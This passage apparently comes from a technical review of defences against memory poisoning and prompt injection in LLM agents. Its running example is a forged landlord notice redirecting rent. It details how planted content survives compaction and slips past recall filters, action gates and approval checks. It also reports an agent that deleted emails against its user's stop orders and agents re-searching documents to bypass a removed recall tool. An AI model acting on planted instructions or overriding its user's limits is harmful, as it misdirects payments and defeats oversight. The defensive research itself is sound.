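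Fei and colleagues found the same difference in live Claude Code sessions running Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 17 summaries that kept an account from a planted instruction, 16 flagged it. When the researchers reduced the notice to a bare field containing the rent account number, every summary that kept the number stated it plainly, and the derived policy allowed the attacker to redirect the rent in 4 of 5 sessions.

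The bound doesn't rule out protecting an account the user has stated. Before compaction, the software has a record of which messages came from the user, so the system doesn't have to rely on the text alone. Compaction discards that record, and the remedy is to preserve it when the messages are compacted.

### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues give the agent and the authoriser different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the policy receives only the user's own messages, word for word. A witnessed-request gate checks these messages before releasing them:

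1. **Authenticate each turn.** When a user message arrives, the software attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The tag also covers the session, the message's number and its origin. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for different text.
2. **Carry the text across compaction.** A trusted program copies every tagged message unchanged. It then computes a second tag over the complete list, in order. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
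3. **Verify before deriving a policy.** The gate checks each message's tag, the tag on the list, and whether the number of messages matches the number that arrived.
4. **Deny on failure.** If any check fails, the system installs an empty policy that allows no tool calls.

Each check blocks a different kind of tampering. Without tags on the messages, an attacker could insert a sentence that the user never wrote. Without a check on the order, an attacker could replay last year's genuine instruction to pay a former landlord. Without a count, an attacker could drop the user's cancellation of a payment they had earlier approved, and the remaining messages would all be genuine but would still show the payment as approved.

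The researchers prove that the policy model receives either exactly the user's messages or nothing, assuming the attacker can't forge tags or reach the keys and counters. An attacker who corrupts the saved records can therefore stop the agent from working, but can't choose what the policy allows.

The gate may also pass on the output of tools the deployer trusts. This trust has to apply to individual fields rather than the tool's whole reply, as with the banking tool that returns a stranger's payment reference.

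### How the gate performed

The main test reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction, with Progent writing the policies:

| Policy derived from | What the agent reads | Policies that allow the attacker's target | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
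| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attacker action succeeded through the gate while the agent read a summary. One succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it also succeeded without compaction, so compaction didn't cause it. The agent also did more of the user's work when the summary wasn't presented as the user's words, which suggests that presenting it that way confused the agent as well as the authoriser.

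Moving the summary out of the request slot did almost as well as the gate in this test, and it is much simpler. But in the rent case, it loses the account the user gave earlier and leaves the recipient open. With the gate in that case, the agent tried to pay the attacker's account 34 times, and the policy blocked every attempt.

Fei and colleagues also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and omitting messages. In 608 trials, the gate either released exactly the user's messages or released nothing. Checking the tags took less than half a millisecond per request.

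OpenAI has introduced a simpler version of the same separation in Codex, where a reviewer called Guardian checks risky tool calls against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. In one test, the researchers edited a saved summary to include the claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the newer one approved none.

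The researchers built a filter based on Guardian's rule, which keeps user messages and excludes those marked as summaries. The filter gave the policy model the same text as the gate did in all 40 episodes when everything ran within a single program. It failed when the records passed through a file that the agent could edit, because it accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied back in. If the software keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write, the gate doesn't need authentication tags.

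### What the gate leaves open

The gate protects what the user has said, but many requests rely on a document for details. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, the agent can't tell from the user's words whether the notice is genuine. The text-only bound still applies to a value taken from a document unless the system can authenticate the document's source. In the main test, the policies that still allowed the attacker's target came from requests in which the user had not specified the recipient.

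This design treats pasted text as the user's own, so a stranger's email pasted into a message would get a valid tag unless the interface marked it as outside content.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions but haven't yet built it into a working product. They also leave longer sessions, memory carried between sessions and reports from sub-agents to future work. Leaving out sub-agents could be a serious gap, because a sub-agent's first "user message" is often a prompt that the parent agent wrote, and tagging it as the user's would repeat the original mistake.

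Some defences depend less on the request slot. DRIFT removes planted instructions before compaction, and in 20 episodes only one summary led to wider permissions. But its filter detects instructions, so a plain account number would probably pass. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, allowed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 episodes after compaction.

### An instruction lost without an attack

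Compaction can also drop a restriction the user set. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. According to her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that "it lost my original instruction".

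The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she sent three messages telling it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it. Cerruti and colleagues report that it deleted more than two hundred emails.

This explanation comes from Yue and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed some. If compaction was the cause, a gate that preserved her words would have kept the restriction available to an authoriser, but a model would still have had to turn it into a rule that blocked deletions.

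### Measuring false permissions in memory

Yue's agent lost a restriction, but a memory can also gain a permission that nobody gave. Cerruti and colleagues built EAL-BENCH to measure both errors in histories with no attacker. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and maintains a memory of who may do what. Another, the executor, receives a request and sees only that memory. A hidden ledger records the true permissions. The requests come in closely matched pairs, one authorised and one not, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

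In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The system has no authority to change the permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored record. The executor then places an unauthorised order for $6,000 of refreshments.

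The errors depended heavily on how the writer updated the memory. When the writer read the whole history at once and filled in a structured record, the executor took 0.8% of unauthorised actions on average. When the writer updated the same kind of record one block of messages at a time, without rereading earlier messages, the average was 27.7%. Finance was the worst of the three fields, with false permissions for 45.4% of unauthorised requests.

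Executors acted on false permissions in 386 of 390 trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced each faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the same requests, only one unauthorised action remained. The executors had relied on the memories they were given, so making them more careful probably would not have helped much unless they could also check the original messages.

Two kinds of mistake caused most of the false permissions. In procurement and finance, writers usually changed a permission because a colleague or a status message repeated an old version of it. In a controlled test, false permissions rose from 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions to 17.5% with two. In cybersecurity, the writer usually tried to record a genuine change, but the software rejected the update, often because it exceeded the size limit, so the old permission stayed active.

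An agent's activity log can add to the problem. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the executors' logged decisions back to the writers, the writers created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. After three rounds, the share of legitimate actions that the executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison runs.

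### The remedies and the legitimate actions they lost

Cerruti and colleagues tested several changes to the structured, step-by-step memory. The figures below combine all three fields and also show legitimate actions for each one.

| Memory design | Unauthorised actions taken | Legitimate actions taken | Legitimate: procurement | Legitimate: cybersecurity | Legitimate: finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
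| No remedy | 23.5% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Keep only records that cite approvers | 7.3% | 53.2% | 12.8% | 88.4% | 28.0% |
| Log each change and let code compute the current state | 9.3% | 68.6% | 92.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Tell the writer to record only approvers' permissions | 15.0% | 89.1% | 98.5% | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| Add a free-text notes field | 14.5% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 84.8% | 97.9% |
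| Rebuild from the full history every three blocks | 4.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% |

Filtering by source is the remedy closest to a permission label. It deleted any record that cited someone without authority, including valid permissions that also cited a colleague, so it blocked almost half of the legitimate actions. It also failed to delete permissions that a real approver had given and later withdrawn. A record's source shows who granted a permission, but the system must separately track what the permission covers and whether it is still in force.

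The change log failed mainly because writers overlooked changes; the code that combined the changes was correct. A missed grant blocked legitimate work, and a missed withdrawal left an old permission active. In finance, the agent carried out only about a quarter of the legitimate actions.

The written instruction was easy to add and worked well where writers had accepted claims from the wrong people. In procurement, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 26.6% to 8.5%, and in finance it fell from 45.9% to 11.8%. The instruction didn't reduce legitimate actions in either field. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled the rate of unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because writers produced more updates that the software rejected. A larger memory worked better there. In a smaller test without the instruction, doubling the size limit reduced the rate from 12.5% to 1.6%.

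Rebuilding from the full history gave the best results overall, but the writer had to process up to three times as much text. The results also depended on timing. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates containing such messages followed the rebuild. In deployment, there is no way to tell when the last misleading message has arrived, so rebuilding just before a consequential action would be safer.

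A model may misinterpret the original messages even when they are kept. When executors read the full cybersecurity history with no memory in between, they took 33.6% of the unauthorised actions. Those histories mixed approvers' decisions with colleagues' remarks and outdated plans, whereas the witnessed-request gate passes on only authenticated messages. The policy model must still work out which of the user's instructions are current, which will be harder if the user has changed the rent arrangements several times.

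## Checking permission levels at recall and before an action

By April the finance agent has a labelled note of the landlord's notice, and the software around it must use the label. The software decides whether to store an item, whether to show it to the model for the current request, and whether to let it determine a tool call. A defence that blocks untrusted content outright makes all three decisions at once, so the agent never keeps the notice and the user can't ask about it later.

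Li and colleagues designed SAFE-Mem to make separate decisions about storing, retrieving and acting on claims. It stores claims from any source, filters what each request may retrieve, and checks the arguments of tool calls.

### SAFE-Mem's recall filter

When a request arrives, SAFE-Mem goes through these steps:

1. **Classify the request.** The agent's model reads the request, before retrieving anything, and decides what kind of claim an answer needs. It also decides whom the request concerns, which is the user unless the request names someone else.
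2. **Filter.** Ordinary code keeps only the claims whose level and scope suffice.
3. **Rank.** The code retrieves the four remaining claims most similar to the request.
4. **Look for contradictions.** A model compares retrieved claims about the same subject. If the claim with the highest authority contradicts weaker ones, it stands and the software marks the others as contested. If claims of equal, highest authority disagree, the software marks them all and the agent reports the disagreement.
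5. **Mark the levels.** The software wraps each item in a marker that gives its effective level, written outside the item's own text.

The filter in step 2 admits a claim when both of these conditions hold:

- level(claim) ≥ kind needed by the request
- the request needs only a description, or the claim's scope includes the person it concerns

Suppose the user told the agent last year which account the landlord uses. The agent then has two account numbers, one from the user and one from the notice.

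| Request | Kind needed | Number from the notice (description) | Number from the user (attribute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did the notice say?" | Description | Admitted | Admitted |
| "Pay the rent" | Attribute | Withheld | Admitted |

The agent uses the note to answer the first request but doesn't use it for the second, although the note hasn't changed. SAFE-Mem also stores the agent's answer to the first request as a description, so asking about the notice doesn't raise its permission level.

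Payments don't quite fit this scheme because they need both a rule about when to pay and a fact about where to pay. If the classifier decided that "pay the rent" needs a rule, the filter would also withhold the user's account number, which is only an attribute. SAFE-Mem can partly fix this by retrieving the user's own sentences as well as the claims extracted from them. A sentence in which the user asked the agent to remember the account has enough authority for any use.

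The classifier never reads stored content, so an attacker can't use a planted note to change its decision. But it can still wrongly decide that a request needs only a description, which lets outside content through the filter. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake on 44.1% of the requests targeted by credential-harvesting attacks, while GPT-5.6-terra made it on none of them.

The filter can also misjudge searches that the agent writes itself. While paying the rent, the agent might search its memory for what the notice said. Taken alone, this search needs only a description, even though the agent may use the result to make the payment. The filter should therefore judge the search by the user's original request, but Li and colleagues leave this to future work.

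### Why the filter comes before the ranking

*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared between agents, uses permissions to filter the candidate records, then uses trust to adjust the scores of those that remain. It does not enforce permissions by lowering search scores, because a record similar enough to the request would still rank highly despite the penalty.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a trust penalty as the only defence. The test used Aegis, Karunanidhi's own memory system, which adds a trust score to a similarity score. Plain false statements making up 1.2% of the memory cut accuracy on a standard benchmark from 85% to 30%. The penalty made no measurable difference. With the default settings, trust could outweigh a similarity lead of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 in similarity from being phrased like the expected questions.

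Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, when similarity could add at most 0.45 to the score. An untrusted item therefore needed a similarity lead of about 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. Accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted content was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved the evidence for none of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The stronger penalty in effect banned untrusted items for every request. SAFE-Mem's filter also bans items, but the ban depends on the request, so the agent can still report what an outside source said.

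### Poison that is stored but not used

Li and colleagues ran SAFE-Mem on the MPBench attacks and tracked the planted content through each stage:

| Model | Stored | Reached the context | Changed the answer | Changed the answer, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 38.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.6% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 49.8% |

Without a defence, the planted content reached the context in 30.2% and 55.7% of cases. On GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem stored the planted content more often than the undefended memory, which stored it in 21.9% of cases, so the protection came from the filter.

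More answers changed than the number of planted items reaching the context would suggest. All the cases shared one memory, so similar content planted in another case could influence an answer. The figures for changed answers may also be somewhat high. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic judge on 33. In 27 of those, the judge had counted an attack and the researchers had not.

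### Withholding an item or labelling it

The software can withhold an item that fails the filter, or show it to the model with a marker that limits it to a description. Li and colleagues tried both, and also measured accuracy on LoCoMo, an attack-free test of recall from long conversations.

| Model | Treatment | Attack success | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | Withheld | 2.6% | 61.3% |
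| GPT-5.6-terra | Labelled | 6.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Withheld | 6.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Labelled | 19.6% | 57.5% |

The two treatments differed only when no stored item passed the filter, which happened for 31% of attack requests on GPT-5.6-terra and 21% on GPT-4o-mini. In these cases, labelling left the planted content in the model's context and relied on the model to follow the marker, which the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, did less reliably.

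Other experiments suggest that warnings are weak protection. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted a false promotion in the memory of an agent that controls access to systems. All five models wrongly granted 72% of requests. Tagging the memory as unverified reduced this to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In related tests, an explicit instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agents also refused to decide even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could check an authoritative directory, they decided every case correctly.

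In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) put a "not validated" notice in front of a recalled instruction to send email to an attacker. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each followed the instruction in all 50 runs. A system prompt rule against acting on recalled email policies prevented this every time with GPT-5.1 but never with GPT-4.1-mini.

Withholding is safer, but it also hides notices that may be genuine. In the rent case, when the user types "pay the rent", the agent pays the old account without a warning because the notice isn't in its context. If the landlord really has changed banks, the rent goes to the wrong account. With labelling, the agent could ask the user about the notice. As a compromise, ordinary code could tell the user that an unverified email about the rent is on file, without showing the email to the model that makes the payment.

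### TMA-NM's action gate

The recall filter can't be the only check, because a misclassified request may let the notice through. An action gate examines the tool call itself. In TMA-NM, Louck's scheme for ranking memory by origin, the gate first identifies the value that makes the call consequential, such as a payee, a recipient or a new setting. It then collects the untrusted items from memory that support that value and takes one of four branches:

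1. **No untrusted item supports the value.** The gate allows the call. A payment to the account the user gave last year goes through here.
2. **Untrusted items support it, but at least two independent trusted parties confirm it.** The gate allows the call.
3. **The user has just approved this exact action.** The gate allows the call and uses up the approval.
4. **None of these applies.** The gate refuses. A payment to the account in the notice ends here, and the agent has to ask the user.

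No model takes part in the decision, so persuasive wording in the notice doesn't affect it. The check takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model that judges the content.

The hard part is working out which stored items support the value. If the gate finds none, it allows the call, so a disguised value can let the attack through. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could also split a value across several notes for the model to combine. The procedure also examines one value at a time, and for a payment the gate would have to check at least the payee and the amount.

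### SAFE-Mem's check on tool arguments

SAFE-Mem's call check looks for identifiers, such as account numbers, in the arguments of a tool call. It ignores any identifier that the user included in the request. For each of the others, it finds the marked items in the context that contain the identifier and takes the highest level among them. It refuses the call if:

highest level < max(kind needed by the request, attribute)

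The minimum of "attribute" matters when the request needs only a description. Suppose the user asks what the notice said, and the agent reads it, then tries to pay the new account. The account number appears only in a description, so the check blocks the payment, even though the recall filter correctly admitted the note.

The check also enforces scope. If an item's authority doesn't cover the user who is asking, the software marks the item as a description. In the EHRAgent tests, SAFE-Mem used this check to block the code for the wrong patient after the model had drafted it.

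When several memories match a tool call, Xu and colleagues' gate uses the least trusted one, the opposite of SAFE-Mem's approach. The gate first looks for explicit references from the tool call to stored memories. If there are none, it converts accounts, addresses and links to a standard form before comparing them with the memory records, so it can match an account number written with different spacing. Using the least trusted match is more cautious, but a stranger might be able to block a legitimate payment by mentioning the landlord's real account in an email. SAFE-Mem's rule avoids this, since the user's own record of the account is enough. Xu and colleagues also set the authority required according to the risk of the action, with separate classes for reading, navigation, actions with outside effects, purchases and credentials.

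All of these gates depend on sufficiently fine-grained labels. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text. A gate that checked only where each document came from let all 40 run. In a separate adaptive test, the paper's own gate, IntentFlow, stopped all but 4 of 42 attacks. Those 4 hid an address or instruction in free text, such as the body of a message. A finance agent that can't pay the forged account could do similar damage by telling the flatmate by email to send the rent there.

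### Attacks that only change an answer

Suppose the user asks "Which account does my landlord use?" and then pays through the bank's own app. If the agent answers with the account number from the notice, the rent goes to the attacker, even though the agent made no tool call that a gate could have checked.

Louck treats an agent's answers as outside TMA-NM's guarantee and reports that stored content still biased them under every defence tested. When Li and colleagues ran TMA-NM in a mode that guarded only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks still affected the answer. The prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also work by influencing answers, specifically recommendations.

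The recall filter covers this case. The question about the landlord's account needs an attribute, so the filter withholds the account number given in the notice. The filter can't help when the user asks what the notice said and then believes it.

### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong's experiments tested what happens between storage and action. In the main test, an agent searched a company's documents for compliance rules and saved what it found. One document was a forged memo that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to email a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent sent mail to the attacker.

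Leong ran nine open-weight models with no defence and with each of six defences. Each combination had 40 attack runs and 40 control runs, for a total of 5,040. The last column excludes two models because some of their results did not recur in later runs.

| Defence | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Trim irrelevant text from the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
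| Scan the user's request for injections | 88.9% | 100% |
| Scan retrieved documents with a small classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Have a small language model judge retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Add security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox: remove the recall tool | 11.1% | 0% |

The first two defences examined the user's request, which never contained the forged memo. The next two examined the memo but classified it as a real policy. Three frontier models later flagged the memo in all 50 of their trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents, but Leong did not test them as part of a running agent. The system prompt rules helped only one model. Without a defence, that model was vulnerable at first but not after a fresh start.

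Leong chose these nine models because they save the instruction, so the test shows only which defences stop them acting on it. A second test covered 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with no defence. (Leong repeated this test in October 2026 after finding a bug in the memory tool, and withdrew the earlier results.) Seven models sent mail to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so in some runs. Others did not store the instruction. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address only as part of a security warning.

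A stored instruction can look harmless until a request gives the agent a reason to act on it. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the attacker's address in 40, 33 and 31 of 40 runs respectively. They never sent anything to it, but they sent almost no other email either. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, the attack succeeded in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

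### Every route to the content needs the check

Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads stored values. This would be drastic for the finance agent, which could no longer read the user's standing orders or the notice. Leong did not measure how much this harms performance on tasks that need memory.

Memory Sandbox also failed when the model could get the same content elsewhere. The forged memo was still in the document collection, and some models searched for it again once they could no longer recall the saved rule. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the attack succeeded against Memory Sandbox in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with GPT-OSS-120B and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. GPT-OSS-120B usually found the memo again during an unrelated session and sent the mail before the user had asked for the update.

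In another test, Leong removed the recall tool only in the last session. GPT-5.1 sent mail to the attacker in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the documents again. When Leong removed document search as well, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini sent nothing to the attacker in 905 runs. The memory bug affected what these runs had saved, so the rates are rough, but the logs clearly show that the injected instructions came through document search.

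Keeping the recall tool but having it return nothing also stopped both models, and neither searched the documents in 295 runs. This is closer to what a recall filter does when it withholds an item. But it isn't dependable. Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on searched the documents after an empty result, and the attack succeeded in all 40 runs.

The finance agent has the same weakness. If the recall filter withholds the notice in April and the agent has no other account for the landlord, it may search the inbox, find the original email and pay the account listed there. SAFE-Mem's call check covers identifiers that come from memory, so it would find no marked item containing the number and would allow the payment, unless the software also marked what the email tool returned.

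The label therefore has to apply to content however it reaches the agent, including through memory, document search, the inbox, saved files and reports from sub-agents. Louck tested this for actions by letting agents look up values over several turns while a monitor kept a record of each value's origin. Undefended agents fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 episodes, and agents behind the gate never did so.

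The action gate is a convenient place to enforce the rule for payments, because every payment goes through the same tool call. Answers have no single point where the rule can be checked, so each tool that can return the notice needs its own recall filter.

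## Letting outside information gain a higher level

The landlord may really have changed banks. If nothing could raise the permission level of an emailed account number, the finance agent could never pay the rent correctly again. Businesses have the same problem when a supplier changes bank accounts or a customer changes address. Schemes for agent memory therefore allow elevation, in which a trusted party's endorsement raises an item's permission level.

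Louck tested TMA-NM without elevation on a benchmark that included tasks requiring the agent to act on outside information that trusted sources had confirmed. The attack success rate stayed at 0%, but average task utility across eight models fell from 96% to 77%. The size of the drop depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains, so it could be larger or smaller in a real office. Elevation doesn't improve security, and it gives attackers a new target.

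### Agreement between trusted parties

TMA-NM raises an item's level when k independent trusted parties (k = 2 by default) confirm the value in it. More copies of the email don't count, because they are untrusted too, and a line in the email claiming that the bank has checked the account doesn't count either.

Louck varied k and the number of parties available to vouch for a legitimate action. The table shows the share of actions that went ahead without the user being asked.

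| Parties required (k) | 1 available | 2 available | 3 available | 4 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising k from 2 to 3 means the agent must ask the user about every action that has exactly two vouchers. Louck does not establish how often an action would have even two vouchers. A tenant might have a letting agency's records and a bank's check on the account holder's name, but many tenants would have only one of these or neither.

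None of the 18 attacks in this test succeeded at any k, but the attacker controlled no trusted party, so the result says little about which k is safe. A separate test gave the attacker control of one or two:

| Parties the attacker controls | k | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, shared domains counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
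| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Louck treats two parties as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared data source. The monitor records each party's domain and rejects confirmations from parties that share one. This works only if the recorded domains are right. Suppose the letting agency updates its records from the same forged notice, and a rent-tracking service copies the agency. The two organisations look separate and agree on the attacker's account. Louck acknowledges that such hidden dependencies remain a risk, and recommends a higher k for large payments and the user's own approval for the most dangerous actions.

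### When agreement is only repetition

Some defences check whether memories agree with one another. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, which has the agent reason from each retrieved memory separately and drops the memories that lead to reasoning outside the consensus. It also saves the failures it detects as lessons for later. An attacker can get around this check by planting enough copies of a claim to make it the consensus.

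Li and colleagues compared A-MemGuard with SAFE-Mem on MPBench attacks that repeat one claim in several wordings:

| Model | Copies | No defence | A-MemGuard | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 45.1% | 36.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 3 | 28.2% | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 5 | 36.7% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

On GPT-4o-mini, attack success against A-MemGuard rose from 36.0% with three copies to 68.1% with five. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies becoming the consensus. But the three-copy and five-copy attacks were different cases, and success rose about as much with no defence. On GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard did slightly better against five copies than against three. These results are therefore weak evidence that extra copies defeat A-MemGuard. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard does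 fail when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows why no rule can solve this from the text alone. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report on it is right with probability p. A second report then agrees with the first. If the second is a copy, the probability that they are right is still p. If it is independent, the probability is:

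p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, a copy leaves the probability at 70%, while an independent report raises it to about 84%. The text of the two reports is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the text must be wrong in at least one.

Bara also had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos, then pooled its estimates as if they were independent. With one report, the 95% intervals contained the true figure 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, they contained it only 26.3% of the time. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, they contained it 92.7% of the time, so the drop in coverage came from sharing a memo, not from the number of reports.

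Detecting copied sources gives only limited protection against false claims. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rules for admitting claims to a memory shared by a team of agents. One type of rule merged near-identical sources and then admitted a claim only if at least two sources remained. Across four models, it admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. It refused exact copies but usually admitted a false claim when the attacker reworded the second source. When the researchers gave the rule a perfect record of which sources were copies, it refused every copy but still admitted 95% of false claims whose second source was wrong without having copied the first.

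PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, lets a shared item be used without further confirmation once enough users have each confirmed its exact content for a given tool. Each identity can endorse an item once, and a qualifying rejection halts the item's promotion until a panel of later users has voted. In trials with up to 90 automated agents, none of the directly injected instructions reached the trusted tier. The guarantee assumes a limit on how many identities the attacker controls, and it depends on how often verifiers make mistakes. Agents that run the same model may also make the same mistakes. In Bara's experiment, the errors in repeated readings by one model had an estimated correlation of 0.72.

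### Approving one action

When too few parties can vouch for the account, TMA-NM asks the user for approval. The approval is a single-use token that records the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a nonce (a number that is never reused). The action gate accepts the token only if the payment matches it, so it rejects the payment if an attacker changes the payee after the user has approved.

The approval covers one payment and leaves the stored note at its old level, so the agent has to ask again in May. PerMIT asks less often because once the user confirms an exact value for a named tool, the agent may reuse that value with that tool. Jiang and colleagues state that the confirmation does not restrict the purpose, the time or the other arguments of the call. An account that the tenant approved for a small key deposit could therefore later receive a whole month's rent.

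Even with single-use tokens, an approval can be used twice if the software issues a second token for it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that the second token passes a check that only rejects used tokens. The system has to record how often the approval itself has been used.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval is protective only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a payer enters is linked to the amount and the payee, the payer sees both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

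A casual "yes" in the agent's own chat meets neither condition. The agent words the question, and anyone who can write in the chat can answer it. In one incident that Kodathala and colleagues cite, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

The paper's own design, ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway writes the approval card from the actual tool call, the user's phone signs a digital fingerprint of that call, and the gateway runs only the call it has stored. In one test of the card, an agent tried to email a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker, and 15 language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the blind copy, and all 15 refused when the card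 listed both recipients. Across the attacks tested, the models caught 98% with the card, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

No people took part in these tests. With a simulated human approver, an agent that kept sending requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Evidence from real users suggests the concern is justified. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the effect.

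A precise card also can't help a user who believes the forgery. To a tenant convinced by the forged notice, a card that correctly lists the new account and the amount will look right. Kodathala and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. Showing the source of the account number, as PerMIT's gate does, would at least remind the tenant that it came from an email. The tenant could then ring the landlord on a phone number from the lease.

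### A request to remember

SAFE-Mem lets the user raise a claim by asking the agent to keep it. A model reads only the user's own sentences and decides whether they ask for something to be remembered, and which of the five kinds of claim the user has in mind. If the user states the content ("remember that I pay bills early"), SAFE-Mem extracts the claim from those words alone. If the user points to a document ("keep the account number in this email"), it raises the claims that the request refers to, but no higher than the kind the user named:

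new level = min(kind of the claim, kind the user asked to keep)

Suppose the landlord's email contains the new account number and the claim that payments to it need no confirmation. When the tenant asks the agent to keep the account number, the number rises from a description to an attribute, and the agent may pay into that account in April. The claim about confirmation can't become a permission, even if the model wrongly treats the request as covering it.

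Li and colleagues tested whether an attack could exploit a genuine request. They paired each of MPBench's 249 requests to remember something with an attack document. On three models, the request raised the level of the user's own claim in 90% to 94% of cases and raised the level of none of the 498 planted claims.

This is good evidence that a planted claim can't gain authority through a request for something else, but it doesn't cover a user who asks for the planted claim itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when a user agrees to an assistant's suggestion to remember a page's recommendation, the recommendation gains authority up to the kind the request names. Conditional-command attacks try to get this agreement by tying the write to an ordinary reply. An interface could reduce the risk by repeating the exact claim and its source before saving it, and by not treating a bare "yes" to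 a question about something else as agreement to save the claim.

When a request points to a document, the document's text also helps determine which claims the request covers. A forger could put a false account number under a heading the user is likely to mention. Requests that point to a document accounted for 103 of the 370 claims that SAFE-Mem raised to a higher level on GPT-5.6-terra.

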